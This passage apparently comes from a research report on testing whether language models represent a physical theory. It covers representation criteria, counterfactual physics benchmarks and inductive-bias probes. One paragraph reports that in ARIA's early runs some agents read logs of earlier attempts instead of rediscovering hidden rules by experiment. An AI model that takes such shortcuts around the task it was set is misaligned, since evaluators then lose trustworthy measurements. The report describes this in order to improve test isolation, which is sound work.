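Yetman proposes four conditions that together are enough for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the thing, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. The state must also play a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Using a map to soak up spilled milk would not count, because a map of a different place would soak it up equally well.

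These conditions are close to Harding's, but Yetman objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task. A map of Toronto explains how someone can walk from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, or between any other two points in the city. If each journey needed its own claim about what the map represents, the claims would explain much less. Yetman grants that this isn't a serious fault for Harding's purpose, which was to study particular language-processing tasks.

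The objection is more serious for a scientific theory. A state that a network used only to calculate how stars bend light might meet Harding's criteria for that task, but that would not show that the network has a theory connecting light with orbits. Any experiment has to use particular tasks, so the practical solution is to list several kinds of problem in advance and require the network to use the same state for all of them.

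Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes it because representing something correctly should explain success, and representing it wrongly should explain failure. But someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right. Whether a representation leads to success depends on how the system uses it as well as on its accuracy.

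The examples show that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure, but errors are still useful to a tester. Suppose a prompt describes a world with γ = 0.5, but the activations show the pattern for γ = 1, and the model gives the answer for γ = 1. This error is better evidence that the model uses its internal state than another correct answer would be, because the state and the prompt imply different answers and the model's answer matches the state. A tester can look for such cases without making them part of the definition of representation.

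Meeting any of these definitions does not settle what the state represents. Yetman discusses the suggestion that language models retrieve stored answers approximately, by grouping similar inputs together. In a hypothetical example, a translation program has learned that "kitten" is *chaton* in French but has never seen "kitty". It translates "kitty" as *chaton* too, because the two English words share several pairs of letters. Yetman says that even this program plausibly uses representations, but they are representations of spelling. Similarly, a model might answer a new question about starlight by finding the most similar question in its training text, in which case it would represent the wording but not gravity.

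### Whether the states are about gravity or about text

Philosophers have several theories of what makes a state represent something. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein review the main ones in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) and argue that language models satisfy key conditions from each. Informational theories require a state to carry information about the thing it represents, and causal theories require it to have the right causal connection with that thing. Structural theories require the relations between states to match the relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map match distances in a city. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of representing, and it acquires this function through a history of selection, such as evolution.

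*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an argument by Mollo and Millière that a language model could meet the teleosemantic condition through training. They argue that training is a form of selection because it preserves internal states for what they do, which gives those states functions. A state with a function can fail to perform it, which would also make room for misrepresentation.

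The contrary argument is that training selects a model's internal states only for predicting text, so they are about only the text. Beckmann and Queloz explain why finding a correlation between those states and the world cannot refute this. Any system that learns to predict data efficiently will form internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the data. Physicists who wrote about starlight were describing a world in which light bends, so some of a model's states should correlate with the bending of light even if they are about only the text.

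A model could represent Newton's theory accurately even though that theory is wrong about Mercury's orbit, so a test for general relativity does not have to settle whether the model represents the world itself. The tester does have to rule out that the internal state tracks some feature of the wording, such as how much a passage sounds like a physics textbook, and can do so by varying the wording and the physics separately. A state for γ should have the same value in a textbook problem and a children's story that both describe a world with γ = 0.5. It should differ between two textbook problems that have nearly identical wording but different values of γ.

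A state that passed these checks could represent the theory even if it were only about the content of physics texts, because that content includes the theory. Whether the model also refers to real stars is a separate question, which would matter more for deciding whether it understands the universe.

### Features, tracked states and circuits

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding in a language model, each with its own kind of internal mechanism. They treat understanding as grasping connections, so each level connects more than the one before.

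A model represents individual concepts as features, which are directions in its activation space that correspond to particular things or properties. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

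Finding a similar feature for general relativity would not be enough to show that a model represents the theory. The feature might respond to any mention of Einstein or curved spacetime, and increasing its activation might make the model bring up black holes in a conversation about cooking. A feature that represents only the topic could have both effects. Changing such a feature would not shift the model's predictions for the deflection of light and the advance of Mercury's perihelion by the amounts the theory requires.

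The next level connects features into facts about the world, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks changes to them. In a gravity problem, the model would need to track which star has which mass and how close the light passes to each. It needs this information to apply general relativity, but it would need nearly all of it to apply Newton's theory too.

At the highest level, a model replaces memorised facts with a compact circuit, a set of connected components that computes the answers from a principle. The clearest sign of this is grokking, in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Beckmann and Queloz report that networks usually become simpler inside during this change.

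Representing a theory requires a mechanism at this highest level, because a theory consists largely of the laws that connect its quantities. It also requires mechanisms at the other two levels, since a circuit that combines γ with the mass of a star needs both values as inputs. A tester who finds a feature for curvature has therefore found a possible part of the theory.

A model can work at different levels on different tasks. Beckmann and Queloz find that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with memorised passages and crude rules of thumb, and they recommend asking which mechanism handles a particular task. For example, a model could recite the Sun's deflection of light, 1.75 arcseconds, from memory but calculate the deflection for an unfamiliar star. Changing the model's internal state for γ would then change its answer for the unfamiliar star but not for the Sun, so someone who tested only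 the Sun would wrongly conclude that the model did not use γ. The best test cases are therefore ones that no textbook contains, such as a ray passing a star of 0.83 solar masses at 3.7 times the star's radius.

### Why almost anything can seem to implement a theory

An objection from the philosophy of computing threatens all of these claims. In the 1980s Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary physical object implements any finite computation, if we can freely choose how to match the object's states to the computation's steps. John Searle similarly argued that a wall is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

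Pairing a system's states with the steps of a calculation does not show that the system performs the calculation. Suppose that calculating the path of a ray of light takes five steps, and that a rock warming in the sun passes through five temperatures. Someone could pair the lowest temperature with the first step, the next with the second, and so on. The rock still would not have calculated the path, because the person who made the pairing did the calculation.

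A researcher could give 200 gravity problems to an untrained network with random weights. Each problem would produce a different pattern of activations, so the researcher could make a table that pairs each pattern with the correct value of γ. With this table, the network would appear to represent γ perfectly.

The answer is to restrict the mapping between states and theory, and several restrictions are necessary:

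- The researcher must fix the mapping before seeing the test problems, and it must work on new ones. The table for the random network has no entry for the 201st problem.
- The mapping must be simple, and an equally simple mapping from the input must not do as well. This is the requirement from Li and colleagues.
- The mapping must hold for what would have happened in other circumstances. If the star had been heavier, a real calculation of the light's path would have gone differently, but the rock would have warmed in the same way.
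- Different variables must correspond to states that can change separately. A tester should be able to change γ while leaving the mass of the star alone.
- The states must cause the output in the way the theory requires. Setting the state to the value for γ = 0.5 has to produce the answers for γ = 0.5.

The last two are the hardest to satisfy by accident. Even a random network might satisfy the first two for some simple quantity, because it can preserve a lot of information about its input. But changing one state in a random network is very unlikely to produce the right changes in its predictions for the deflection of light and Mercury's orbit while leaving its prediction for the length of Mercury's year unchanged.

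### Claims that a tester can choose from

The word "represents" covers several claims of different strengths, and a tester should choose one before running an experiment. The table applies these claims to γ. Each claim adds something to the one above it, so the observation in the last column would refute the claim in its row but not the weaker ones above.

| Claim | What it means | What would refute it |
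|---|---|---|
| The quantity is decodable | A simple readout, fixed in advance, recovers γ from the activations on new problems | The readout does no better than an equally simple readout from the input, or from an untrained network |
| The model uses the quantity | The state for γ helps to produce the answers to one kind of problem | Changing the state does not move the deflection for an unfamiliar star towards its value for the new γ |
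| Several predictions share the quantity | The same state contributes to the answers about light, radar and Mercury | The deflection changes correctly, but Mercury's advance stays the same or changes by the wrong amount |
| Several predictions share the laws | The network derives these answers from one description of curved spacetime | Changing how curvature weakens with distance inside the network alters the answers about light but not those about radar |
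| The theory is available for many purposes | The same mechanism works when the model solves problems, checks someone else's work or writes a story | Changing the mechanism affects textbook problems but makes no difference to the same physics in other settings |

The claim that the model uses the quantity is the weakest one that meets this report's definition of an internal representation, but it shows only that the model represents γ. The claim that several predictions share γ still doesn't show that the model represents the theory, because a network could feed one value of γ into three memorised formulas. The claim about shared laws is the weakest one that justifies saying the model "represents the weak-field part of general relativity".

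The weakest claim should state only that γ is linearly decodable from the activations the tester examined, because that is all the tester can refute if a linear readout fails to find γ. The network could still hold γ in a form the readout cannot recover, or use other variables that give the same metric.

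## Testing by behaviour: telling a theory from recited text

These five claims are all about the inside of a network, so a model's answers alone cannot establish any of them. Behavioural tests, which use only the answers, can still rule out rival hypotheses. If these tests show that a model is reciting, there is little point in searching its activations for a theory. They are also the only option for outsiders when a developer keeps a model's weights private.

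### Why ordinary physics questions no longer help

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. According to Zhang, experts in the relevant field score 65% on it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, scored 59.4%. The leading models of 2026 get close to the maximum score on graduate-level tests of this kind, so the tests can no longer distinguish strong models from one another, let alone a model that has a theory from one that recites it.

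Training text can spoil a test even if it doesn't contain the test questions. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compare a model that has seen three school maths problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second can complete a familiar pattern. Problems about starlight passing the Sun are probably common enough in training text for a model to answer them by completing a pattern too.

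Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found a way to measure how much it matters whether a model has seen the test. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's practice questions and another directly on its test questions, then gave both copies the test:

gap = (score after training on the test − score after training on practice questions) / score after training on the test

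A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained with reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for correct final answers. It scored almost the same on a maths benchmark after training on the practice questions (74.04%) as after training on the test itself (74.00%). When the model instead learned to imitate written solutions, it scored 42.0% after training on the practice questions and 64.2% after training on the test, a difference of about 35% of the higher score.

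Chen and colleagues conclude that the test questions resemble the practice questions so closely that calling them "unseen" means little. The result might also mean that reinforcement learning doesn't store individual answers. Either way, a tester cannot assume that a new, secret set of textbook-style questions measures more than the effect of practice.

### Changing the words and the numbers

Nwadike and colleagues define memorisation as near-exact reproduction of text, which usually survives only small changes to the wording. The simplest test is therefore to change the wording and numbers and see whether accuracy drops. Zhang describes a 2024 benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, that does this for school maths. In one version, which adds an irrelevant remark to each problem, accuracy fell by more than 60 percentage points. Another benchmark, ABench-Physics, turns each physics problem into a series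 of variants and gives credit only if the model solves them all.

A tester can ask how much a star bends a ray of light, varying the star's mass and the ray's distance from it. With three digits for each, there are about 800,000 versions of the question, far more than any textbook contains. A model that answers a random sample of them correctly is not reciting sentences, but it may still be using the memorised formula 4GM/(c²d), which covers every version.

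Reversing the question makes the test a little harder. For example, a tester could give the deflection of light by a star and ask for the star's mass. Nwadike and colleagues cite evidence that a model can state a fact in one direction but fail when asked for it in the other. The reversed question catches a model that has learned only to associate one phrase with another, but a model that can rearrange a formula will still pass.

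### Hiding the subject

A memorised formula needs a cue, such as "deflection" or "starlight", so a tester can describe the same situation without those words. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to research problems in *AInstein*. The first version of their project, which they described at the NeurIPS conference, recast landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's usual terms.

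In the full study, a language model rewrote the abstracts of 1,214 machine-learning papers as problem statements that left out the solution. Other models, whose training data ended before the papers' submission deadline, proposed solutions and revised them after criticism. A judging model rated more than 70% of the proposals as feasible and complete, but fewer than 19% strictly matched the published solution. Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were solving problems rather than recalling answers. They also found that the models did well with familiar methods but failed when a solution required an analogy from another field.

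Twenty researchers compared some of the proposals with published solutions to newer problems, without knowing which were which. In 73.5% of the cases where they had a preference, they thought the model's proposal solved the problem better. They did not try the proposals out.

A machine-learning problem can have many good solutions, so a low match with existing solutions suggests that the model did not copy. That argument doesn't apply to general relativity, where the correct deflection is the same number whether a model recites it or derives it.

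Disguising a problem also works only if the model doesn't recognise the original. A strong model may recognise a heavy ball and a bent ray whatever they are called, translate the problem back into physics and use the usual formula. A tester can check for this afterwards by showing the model the puzzle in a separate session and asking which known theory it resembles.

### Checking that linked answers agree

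If a model derives several answers from one theory, the answers should be consistent with each other even when they are wrong. In the earlier example, the Sun bends grazing starlight by 1.58 arcseconds, and Mercury's extra advance should be 37.2 arcseconds a century. Suppose the model is given the deflection and answers 40 for the advance. The tester can then open a new session, give 40 as the measured advance and ask for the deflection. The model will answer 1.58 if it uses the same mistaken rule in both directions, or 1.66 if it uses the correct formulas the second time.

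The new session prevents the model from copying its earlier answer from the conversation. Even then, this test can reveal that a model uses separate formulas only if those formulas conflict, so it cannot detect separate formulas that are all correct.

### Changing the laws

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design behind most counterfactual tests of language models. It describes a task as a function of an input and a world, meaning the conditions the task normally takes for granted. Ordinary tests change the input, while these tests change the world but keep the general procedure. For instance, 27 plus 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. Someone who understands carrying can do both sums, but someone who has only memorised base-10 sums can't do the second.

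Wu and colleagues built 11 such tasks, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a programming language that counts from 1 instead of 0. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all now several generations old. The models did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. GPT-4's accuracy at addition fell from over 95% in base 10 to under 20% in base 9, according to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

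That conclusion holds only if the changed task is about as hard as the original, because otherwise the drop may reflect difficulty. The model must also have understood the new conditions, which Wu and colleagues checked with simple questions, such as which number comes next in base 9.

Chen and colleagues later found similar drops in newer but small models. They rewrote maths problems so that each stated a false rule, such as that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20, not 14. A 7-billion-weight model scored 74.8% on the ordinary problems and 41.2% on the changed ones, and a 3-billion-weight model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Three PhD students checked 50 of the changed problems and found about 95% of them solvable, so faulty questions explain little of the drop. The changed problems may still have been harder, since the rewriting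 did more than swap one symbol for another.

### Three worlds with different physics

In all of these tests, the prompt states the new rule. In July 2026, Zhang published a harder test in which the model has to work out the rule from observations. Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, so the kinds of error matter more than the scores.

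Zhang wrote observations of three imaginary worlds in everyday language:

- **The F = mv world**, with 12 observations. Force sets an object's speed and not its acceleration, so a block moves at full pace the instant someone pulls it and halts the instant they let go.
- **The Aristotelian world**, also with 12. Heavy things fall faster, a cart stops when nobody pushes it, and the heavens follow their own rules.
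- **Decay World**, with 10. Every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% a second, from the swing of a pendulum to the temperature of a sealed cup of water.

Each trial had four stages. The model proposed rules that explained the observations, rewrote them so that someone else could apply them, used them to answer questions about five new situations, and checked its work for errors. Zhang ran each stage in a new session and passed on only the text of earlier answers. The instructions for the first stage banned words such as "acceleration" and "energy", so that the model could not simply name a familiar theory.

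Zhang fixed the questions and pass criteria before collecting any data. Each model made five attempts at each world. Two language models judged every answer, and a person settled their disagreements. To pass, an attempt had to succeed at the first three stages, including every new situation. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to be well organised, without repetition or invented mechanisms.

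| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The totals combine different kinds of failure. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials but failed three because its rules were repetitive or disconnected. Nine of the 15 trials pass if only the physics is counted. Gemini's failures look much more like recitation, because in four of its five trials it explained the observations with the ordinary law, F = ma, which they contradict.

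In the Aristotelian world, most errors were also leaks from modern physics. For example, one set of Claude's rules described bodies as "denser", although density was a banned concept. But some of the marking is questionable. One situation involved a feather in a chamber without air, and the answer marked correct was that such a chamber cannot exist. The 12 observations don't rule out a vacuum, so a model that reasoned carefully from them could fail a question it could have passed by remembering what Aristotle said.

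Zhang counted 60 numerical predictions in Decay World, and none had the wrong direction of change. The models gave the right amount in 37 of them and the wrong amount in 23, usually because they used a relation from ordinary physics. A common mistake was to treat energy as the thing that decays. If a pendulum's energy fell by 1% a second, its swing would shrink by only about 0.5% a second. A swing of 10° would then be 8.6° after 30 seconds, but the correct answer is 7.4°.

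The score of zero makes the performance look worse than it was. A model that got each of the four numerical questions right 62% of the time would get all four right in only about one trial in seven. Decay World may also be inconsistent. Zhang says gravity works there as usual, and under ordinary gravity a marble speeds up as its orbit shrinks, but in Decay World its speed is supposed to fall along with everything else. A model that applied the 1% loss to the marble's speed and then used ordinary gravity would find that an orbit of 1 metre shrinks to about 0.30 metres in a minute, while Zhang's answer is 0.55. Some of the 23 amounts marked wrong may therefore be defensible.

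The first stage of Decay World gives the most relevant result on whether a model has a theory or a patchwork. Eight trials failed at that stage, four of them because the rules lacked the statement that a single rate applies to everything. The models could describe how the spring, the cup, the top and the orbit each decayed without connecting them. Zhang acknowledges that five trials per model are too few to compare the models with each other.

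The study also shows that the graders can be unreliable. On the disputed cases in the Aristotelian world, the GPT judge agreed with the human auditor 14 times out of 17, but in the F = mv world it agreed only 2 times out of 12. In Decay World it sometimes reported banned words that the answer did not contain. The models were also poor at checking their own work, reporting no error in at least two thirds of the trials that contained a mistake in the first three stages.

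### Worlds that a model can experiment on

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a test in which language models could choose what to observe, unlike Zhang's models, which had to work with the observations they were given. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built a system called Albert, in which copies of a language model take different roles. One makes the initial observations, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third chooses among them, and a fourth carries out the chosen experiment with simulated instruments. The process repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

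ARIA placed Albert in five virtual worlds, one each for physics, chemistry, ecology, genetics, and cause and effect. Each world had about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth, and ARIA has kept the details secret so that they don't end up in training text. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every rule of the cause-and-effect world, and GPT-5.5 missed one. In physics, ecology and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five rules.

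These scores are generous because ARIA counted only the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong rules, so a long list of guesses could score well. Because the hidden rules are secret, outsiders also cannot check how far they differ from textbook ones. Still, the test makes recitation much harder, and ARIA reports a large improvement over about six months.

In early runs, when old logs or shared folders were visible, some agents tried to read about previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules by experiment. ARIA points out that this was rational, since old logs are useful evidence, but it meant the runs were no longer independent. ARIA now isolates the runs. Anyone testing a model's grasp of general relativity needs to take the same precaution with web search, files and memory from earlier sessions, because a model that can look up the answer doesn't even need to have memorised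 it.

### A disguised problem under a changed law

One item can combine a disguise with a changed law. The tester could write:

> A heavy round stone tugs every passing thread of glow straight towards its centre. The threads always travel at the same pace. Whenever the distance from the centre doubles, the tug becomes one eighth as strong. A thread that passes 3 spans from the centre turns by 12 marks, where a mark is a millionth of a full circle. How many marks does a thread turn if it passes 6 spans from the centre?

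The thread of glow is a ray of light and the stone is a star. In the real world, gravity at twice the distance is a quarter as strong, and light bends half as much. Here the tug weakens faster. At each point on the more distant path, it is one eighth as strong as at the matching point on the nearer path, but it acts over a stretch twice as long. The total sideways push is therefore 1/8 × 2 = 1/4 as large, and the thread turns by 3 marks.

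| Answer | Likely source |
|---|---|
| 6 marks | The real rule, that bending halves when the distance doubles |
| 1.5 marks | The "one eighth" in the prompt, copied without working out the path |
| 3 marks | The law stated in the prompt |

The answer of 1.5 marks matters because a model can avoid reciting real physics and still not reason from the new law. Changing the second distance to 9 spans provides a check because the three answers become 4, 0.44 and 1.33 marks.

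Two further questions help to interpret a wrong answer. Following Wu and colleagues, the tester can ask how strong the tug is at 6 spans compared with 3. If the model answers a quarter, it has not taken in the premise. The tester can also pose the same problem with a tug that weakens to a quarter when the distance doubles, as in reality. If the model correctly answers 6 marks to this version but cannot reach the correct answer of 3 marks in the original, arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

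This item tests whether a model follows the stated law or recites the real one, but it can't tell Einstein's theory from Newton's, because doubling the distance halves the bending in both. To tell them apart, the tester has to change something that only general relativity contains, such as how quickly the curvature of space weakens. The earlier example with the answers 0.66 and 0.88 arcseconds does this, and a tester could disguise it in the same way.

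### What a failure means

A model might fail because it rejects the premise. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these refusals from other failures by scoring answers to counterfactual physics questions from 0 to 3. An answer gets 3 if it applies the new law correctly, 2 if it tries to apply it but makes a significant error, and 1 if it falls back on real physics. A refusal gets 0. Refusals are weak evidence about what the model represents. Telling the model to treat the observations as given, as Zhang did, should make them less common.

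A model can also accept the premise but fail to keep to it throughout its answer. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, studied answers to 220 open-ended what-if questions and found that fluent answers often drifted from the premise or left gaps in the chain of causes. The tester should therefore read the steps as well as the final number.

The answer of 6 marks, which follows real physics, is the hardest to interpret. A model that had only memorised a rule about starlight would give it, but so might a model whose internal representation of real gravity was too detailed for a few lines of prompt to override. Physicists have the same trouble when they try to imagine a world with different laws. The answer is therefore evidence that the model didn't follow the stated law, but much weaker evidence that it lacks a theory of real gravity.

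### What a success means

An answer of 3 marks has a different problem, because the prompt contains everything needed to reach it. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a single pass through a network allows only a fixed number of steps, and that writing out intermediate steps lets a model carry out much longer calculations. A model could read the law in the prompt, work through the geometry in writing and get the right answer without any stored theory of gravity.

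Asking for the number without written steps rules out this explanation but makes arithmetic errors more likely. A better test leaves part of the theory out of the prompt. If the tester says only that mass curves space half as much as in reality, and asks how far Mercury's orbit turns, the model has to supply the rest of general relativity itself. A model trained on text without the theory should be able to solve the problem of the threads but not this one. Memorised formulas would still be enough, however, unless no published formula covers the change.

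### Block's machine

Blockhead, a machine imagined by Ned Block, could get a perfect score on all these tests, even though it would contain only stored text and nothing in it would correspond to a star, a ray or a law. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation up to some length. To reply, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the present one and types the next line. If the programmers had worked out the answers to the problem of the threads and every variant of it, the machine would answer them all correctly.

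The usual reply is that no one could build such a lookup table. Suppose a conversation is 100 tokens long and only ten tokens would make sense at each point. There would be 10^100 possible conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A language model with 10^12 weights could not store a table that size. If it answers a vast range of new questions well, it must be computing many of its answers rather than looking them up.

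Block's point still holds, because he needed only a machine that is possible in principle to show that the same behaviour can come from very different mechanisms. But the reply is useful for testing a real model, because it means that correct answers to varied questions are evidence against memorisation. A model could have memorised the answers to 500 published problems, but it could not have memorised enough answers to handle a random sample from billions of possible problems.

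The size argument does not rule out a patchwork of formulas, because a few hundred of them would take up almost none of a model's weights.

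## Testing by adaptation: what a model learns from a few new examples

A model with a collection of separate formulas may answer every test question as well as a model with a theory, but the two should learn new things differently. Suppose a physicist sees ten values of an unnamed quantity for a planet at different distances from its star, and the value falls to a quarter whenever the distance doubles. The physicist will probably guess that the quantity is a force and use an inverse-square law to predict the values at other distances. Many other formulas fit the same ten values, so the guess reflects a theory the physicist already knew.

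A learner's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to choose when many functions fit the few examples it has seen. The no-free-lunch theorem is, roughly, that no learning method beats another on average across all possible functions, so a learner can do well from few examples only by favouring some functions over others.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this idea, called the inductive bias probe. The test uses only the model's predictions after it has learned from new examples and, despite the word "probe", does not read the model's activations.

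### How the test works

1. The researcher picks a world model and writes down a state mapping, φ, which assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. In a board game, x could be the list of moves so far and φ(x) the resulting board.
2. The researcher creates many small datasets that are consistent with the world model, meaning that the output depends only on the state. In a simple world, each state gets a 0 or a 1 at random, so two inputs with the same state always have the same output.
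3. The researcher fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on each dataset and collects its predictions for inputs that the dataset left out.
4. The researcher compares the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the datasets.

Accuracy would be the wrong measure, because a small dataset leaves more than one reasonable way to fill in the rest. Vafa and colleagues use two other scores. R-IB measures whether the model respects states, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes them:

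R-IB = probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

Here m(x) is a fine-tuned copy's prediction for x, and the probabilities run over datasets and pairs of inputs.

A small example shows how the scores behave. A counter starts at position 1 on a line with only two positions, and each input is a list of moves:

| Input | Final position (the state) | Number of moves |
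|---|---|---|
| stay | 1 | 1 |
| right, left | 1 | 2 |
| right | 2 | 1 |
| right, stay | 2 | 2 |

In each round, the researcher gives each position a random label, 0 or 1, and shows the learner the labels of "stay" and "right, stay". The learner has to predict the other two. If it tracks the position, it will give "right, left" the same label as "stay". If it only counts moves, it will give "right, left" the same label as "right, stay". Over the four equally likely ways to label the positions, and counting all four inputs, the scores are:

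| Learner | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the position | 1 | 0.5 |
| Counts the moves | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always predicts 0 | 1 | 0 |

The learner that always predicts 0 has a perfect R-IB, so the test needs both scores. Even the learner that tracks the position gets only 0.5 for D-IB, because two positions receive the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

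Planets can be anywhere, so two orbits almost never have exactly the same state. For such cases, the test measures how similar the predictions for two inputs are, averaged over the datasets:

I(x, x′) = −average of (m(x) − m(x′))²

The researcher then calculates the same quantity for an oracle, a learner that receives the true state directly and trains on the same examples. If the model's inductive bias matches the world model, its predictions for any pair of inputs will be as similar to each other as the oracle's are.

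### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded the positions as coordinates, 20 billion tokens in all, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The model had 109 million parameters. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (an R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stood still.

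They then made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a linear function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After fine-tuning, the network often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state, so its inductive bias was not towards Newton's description of the system.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the observations. Its predictions for the rest were poor. The oracle in this experiment predicted the forces well, basing each prediction only on the two training examples with the most similar true states.

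To see what law the network was following, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five random samples of the network's predictions:

| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
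| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out the distance r. Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on the oracle's predictions and got Newton's law all five times.

The paper concludes that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same pool of test orbits. A simpler explanation is that no short formula fits the network's predictions, so the search returned a different bad fit each time. Under either explanation, the network was not using Newton's law.

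The oracle also had an advantage because it received the planet's mass directly. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier star hardly does, for the same reason that heavy and light bodies fall together. The network therefore could not calculate the size of the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from every test orbit in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal both masses, but the search still returned a wrong formula, m₁/e^r. In the solar system experiment, they rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass didn't matter, and the predictions were poor there too.

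They also tested a transformer trained on 20 million games of the board game Othello. It chose a legal move 99.9% of the time but scored no better on the test than an untrained copy, with 0.70 against 0.71 for R-IB and 0.62 against 0.84 for D-IB. For pairs of different boards, its D-IB was 0.46 when they allowed the same next moves and 0.63 when they allowed different ones. The network seems to have grouped boards partly by their legal moves, which were all it needed for its original task. A language model might similarly retain only as much of general relativity as it needs to predict the next word of a physics text.

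The network may still have learned something about the board despite its low scores. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to identify which colour had more tiles, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network with no earlier training on games.

### Three language models and an unnamed quantity

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, gave the size of the force at ten of them, and asked the model to predict the rest. They labelled the numbers "outcomes" without saying that they were forces. Most of the predictions across five solar systems were poor. Symbolic regression fitted simpler formulas to these predictions than to the orbit network's, but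 Vafa and colleagues say that this may be because the experiment was smaller.

Leaving out the word "force" removes the cue for Newton's formula, but the model then has to recognise the quantity itself, and a model that represents Newton's theory might still fail to do that. In the example prompt that Vafa and colleagues published, the planet's distance from the sun is about 27.0 at the first position and 25.6 at the last. A force proportional to 1/r² would be 11% larger at the last position, and one proportional to 1/r would be 5% larger. Telling the two apart takes careful arithmetic with rounded coordinates, and the model then has to write out 450 numbers. The poor results are therefore weak evidence about what these models represent.

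As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the test with unnamed outcomes using newer models. That test examines which law a model uses by default when nobody asks for one. Zhang tested newer models on the imaginary worlds described in the previous section, but asked them to state the rules. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) also tests whether a language model can find a law when asked. The model submits a law for a simulated world as computer code, along with an explanation that another model grades. In one published example, the model proposed that gravity in a two-dimensional world weakens as 1/r instead of 1/r².

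### A network that learned Kepler's theory

Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that the question was whether AI systems have so far moved from predictions to world models, not whether they can. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that small changes to training can lead a transformer to encode the force almost perfectly.

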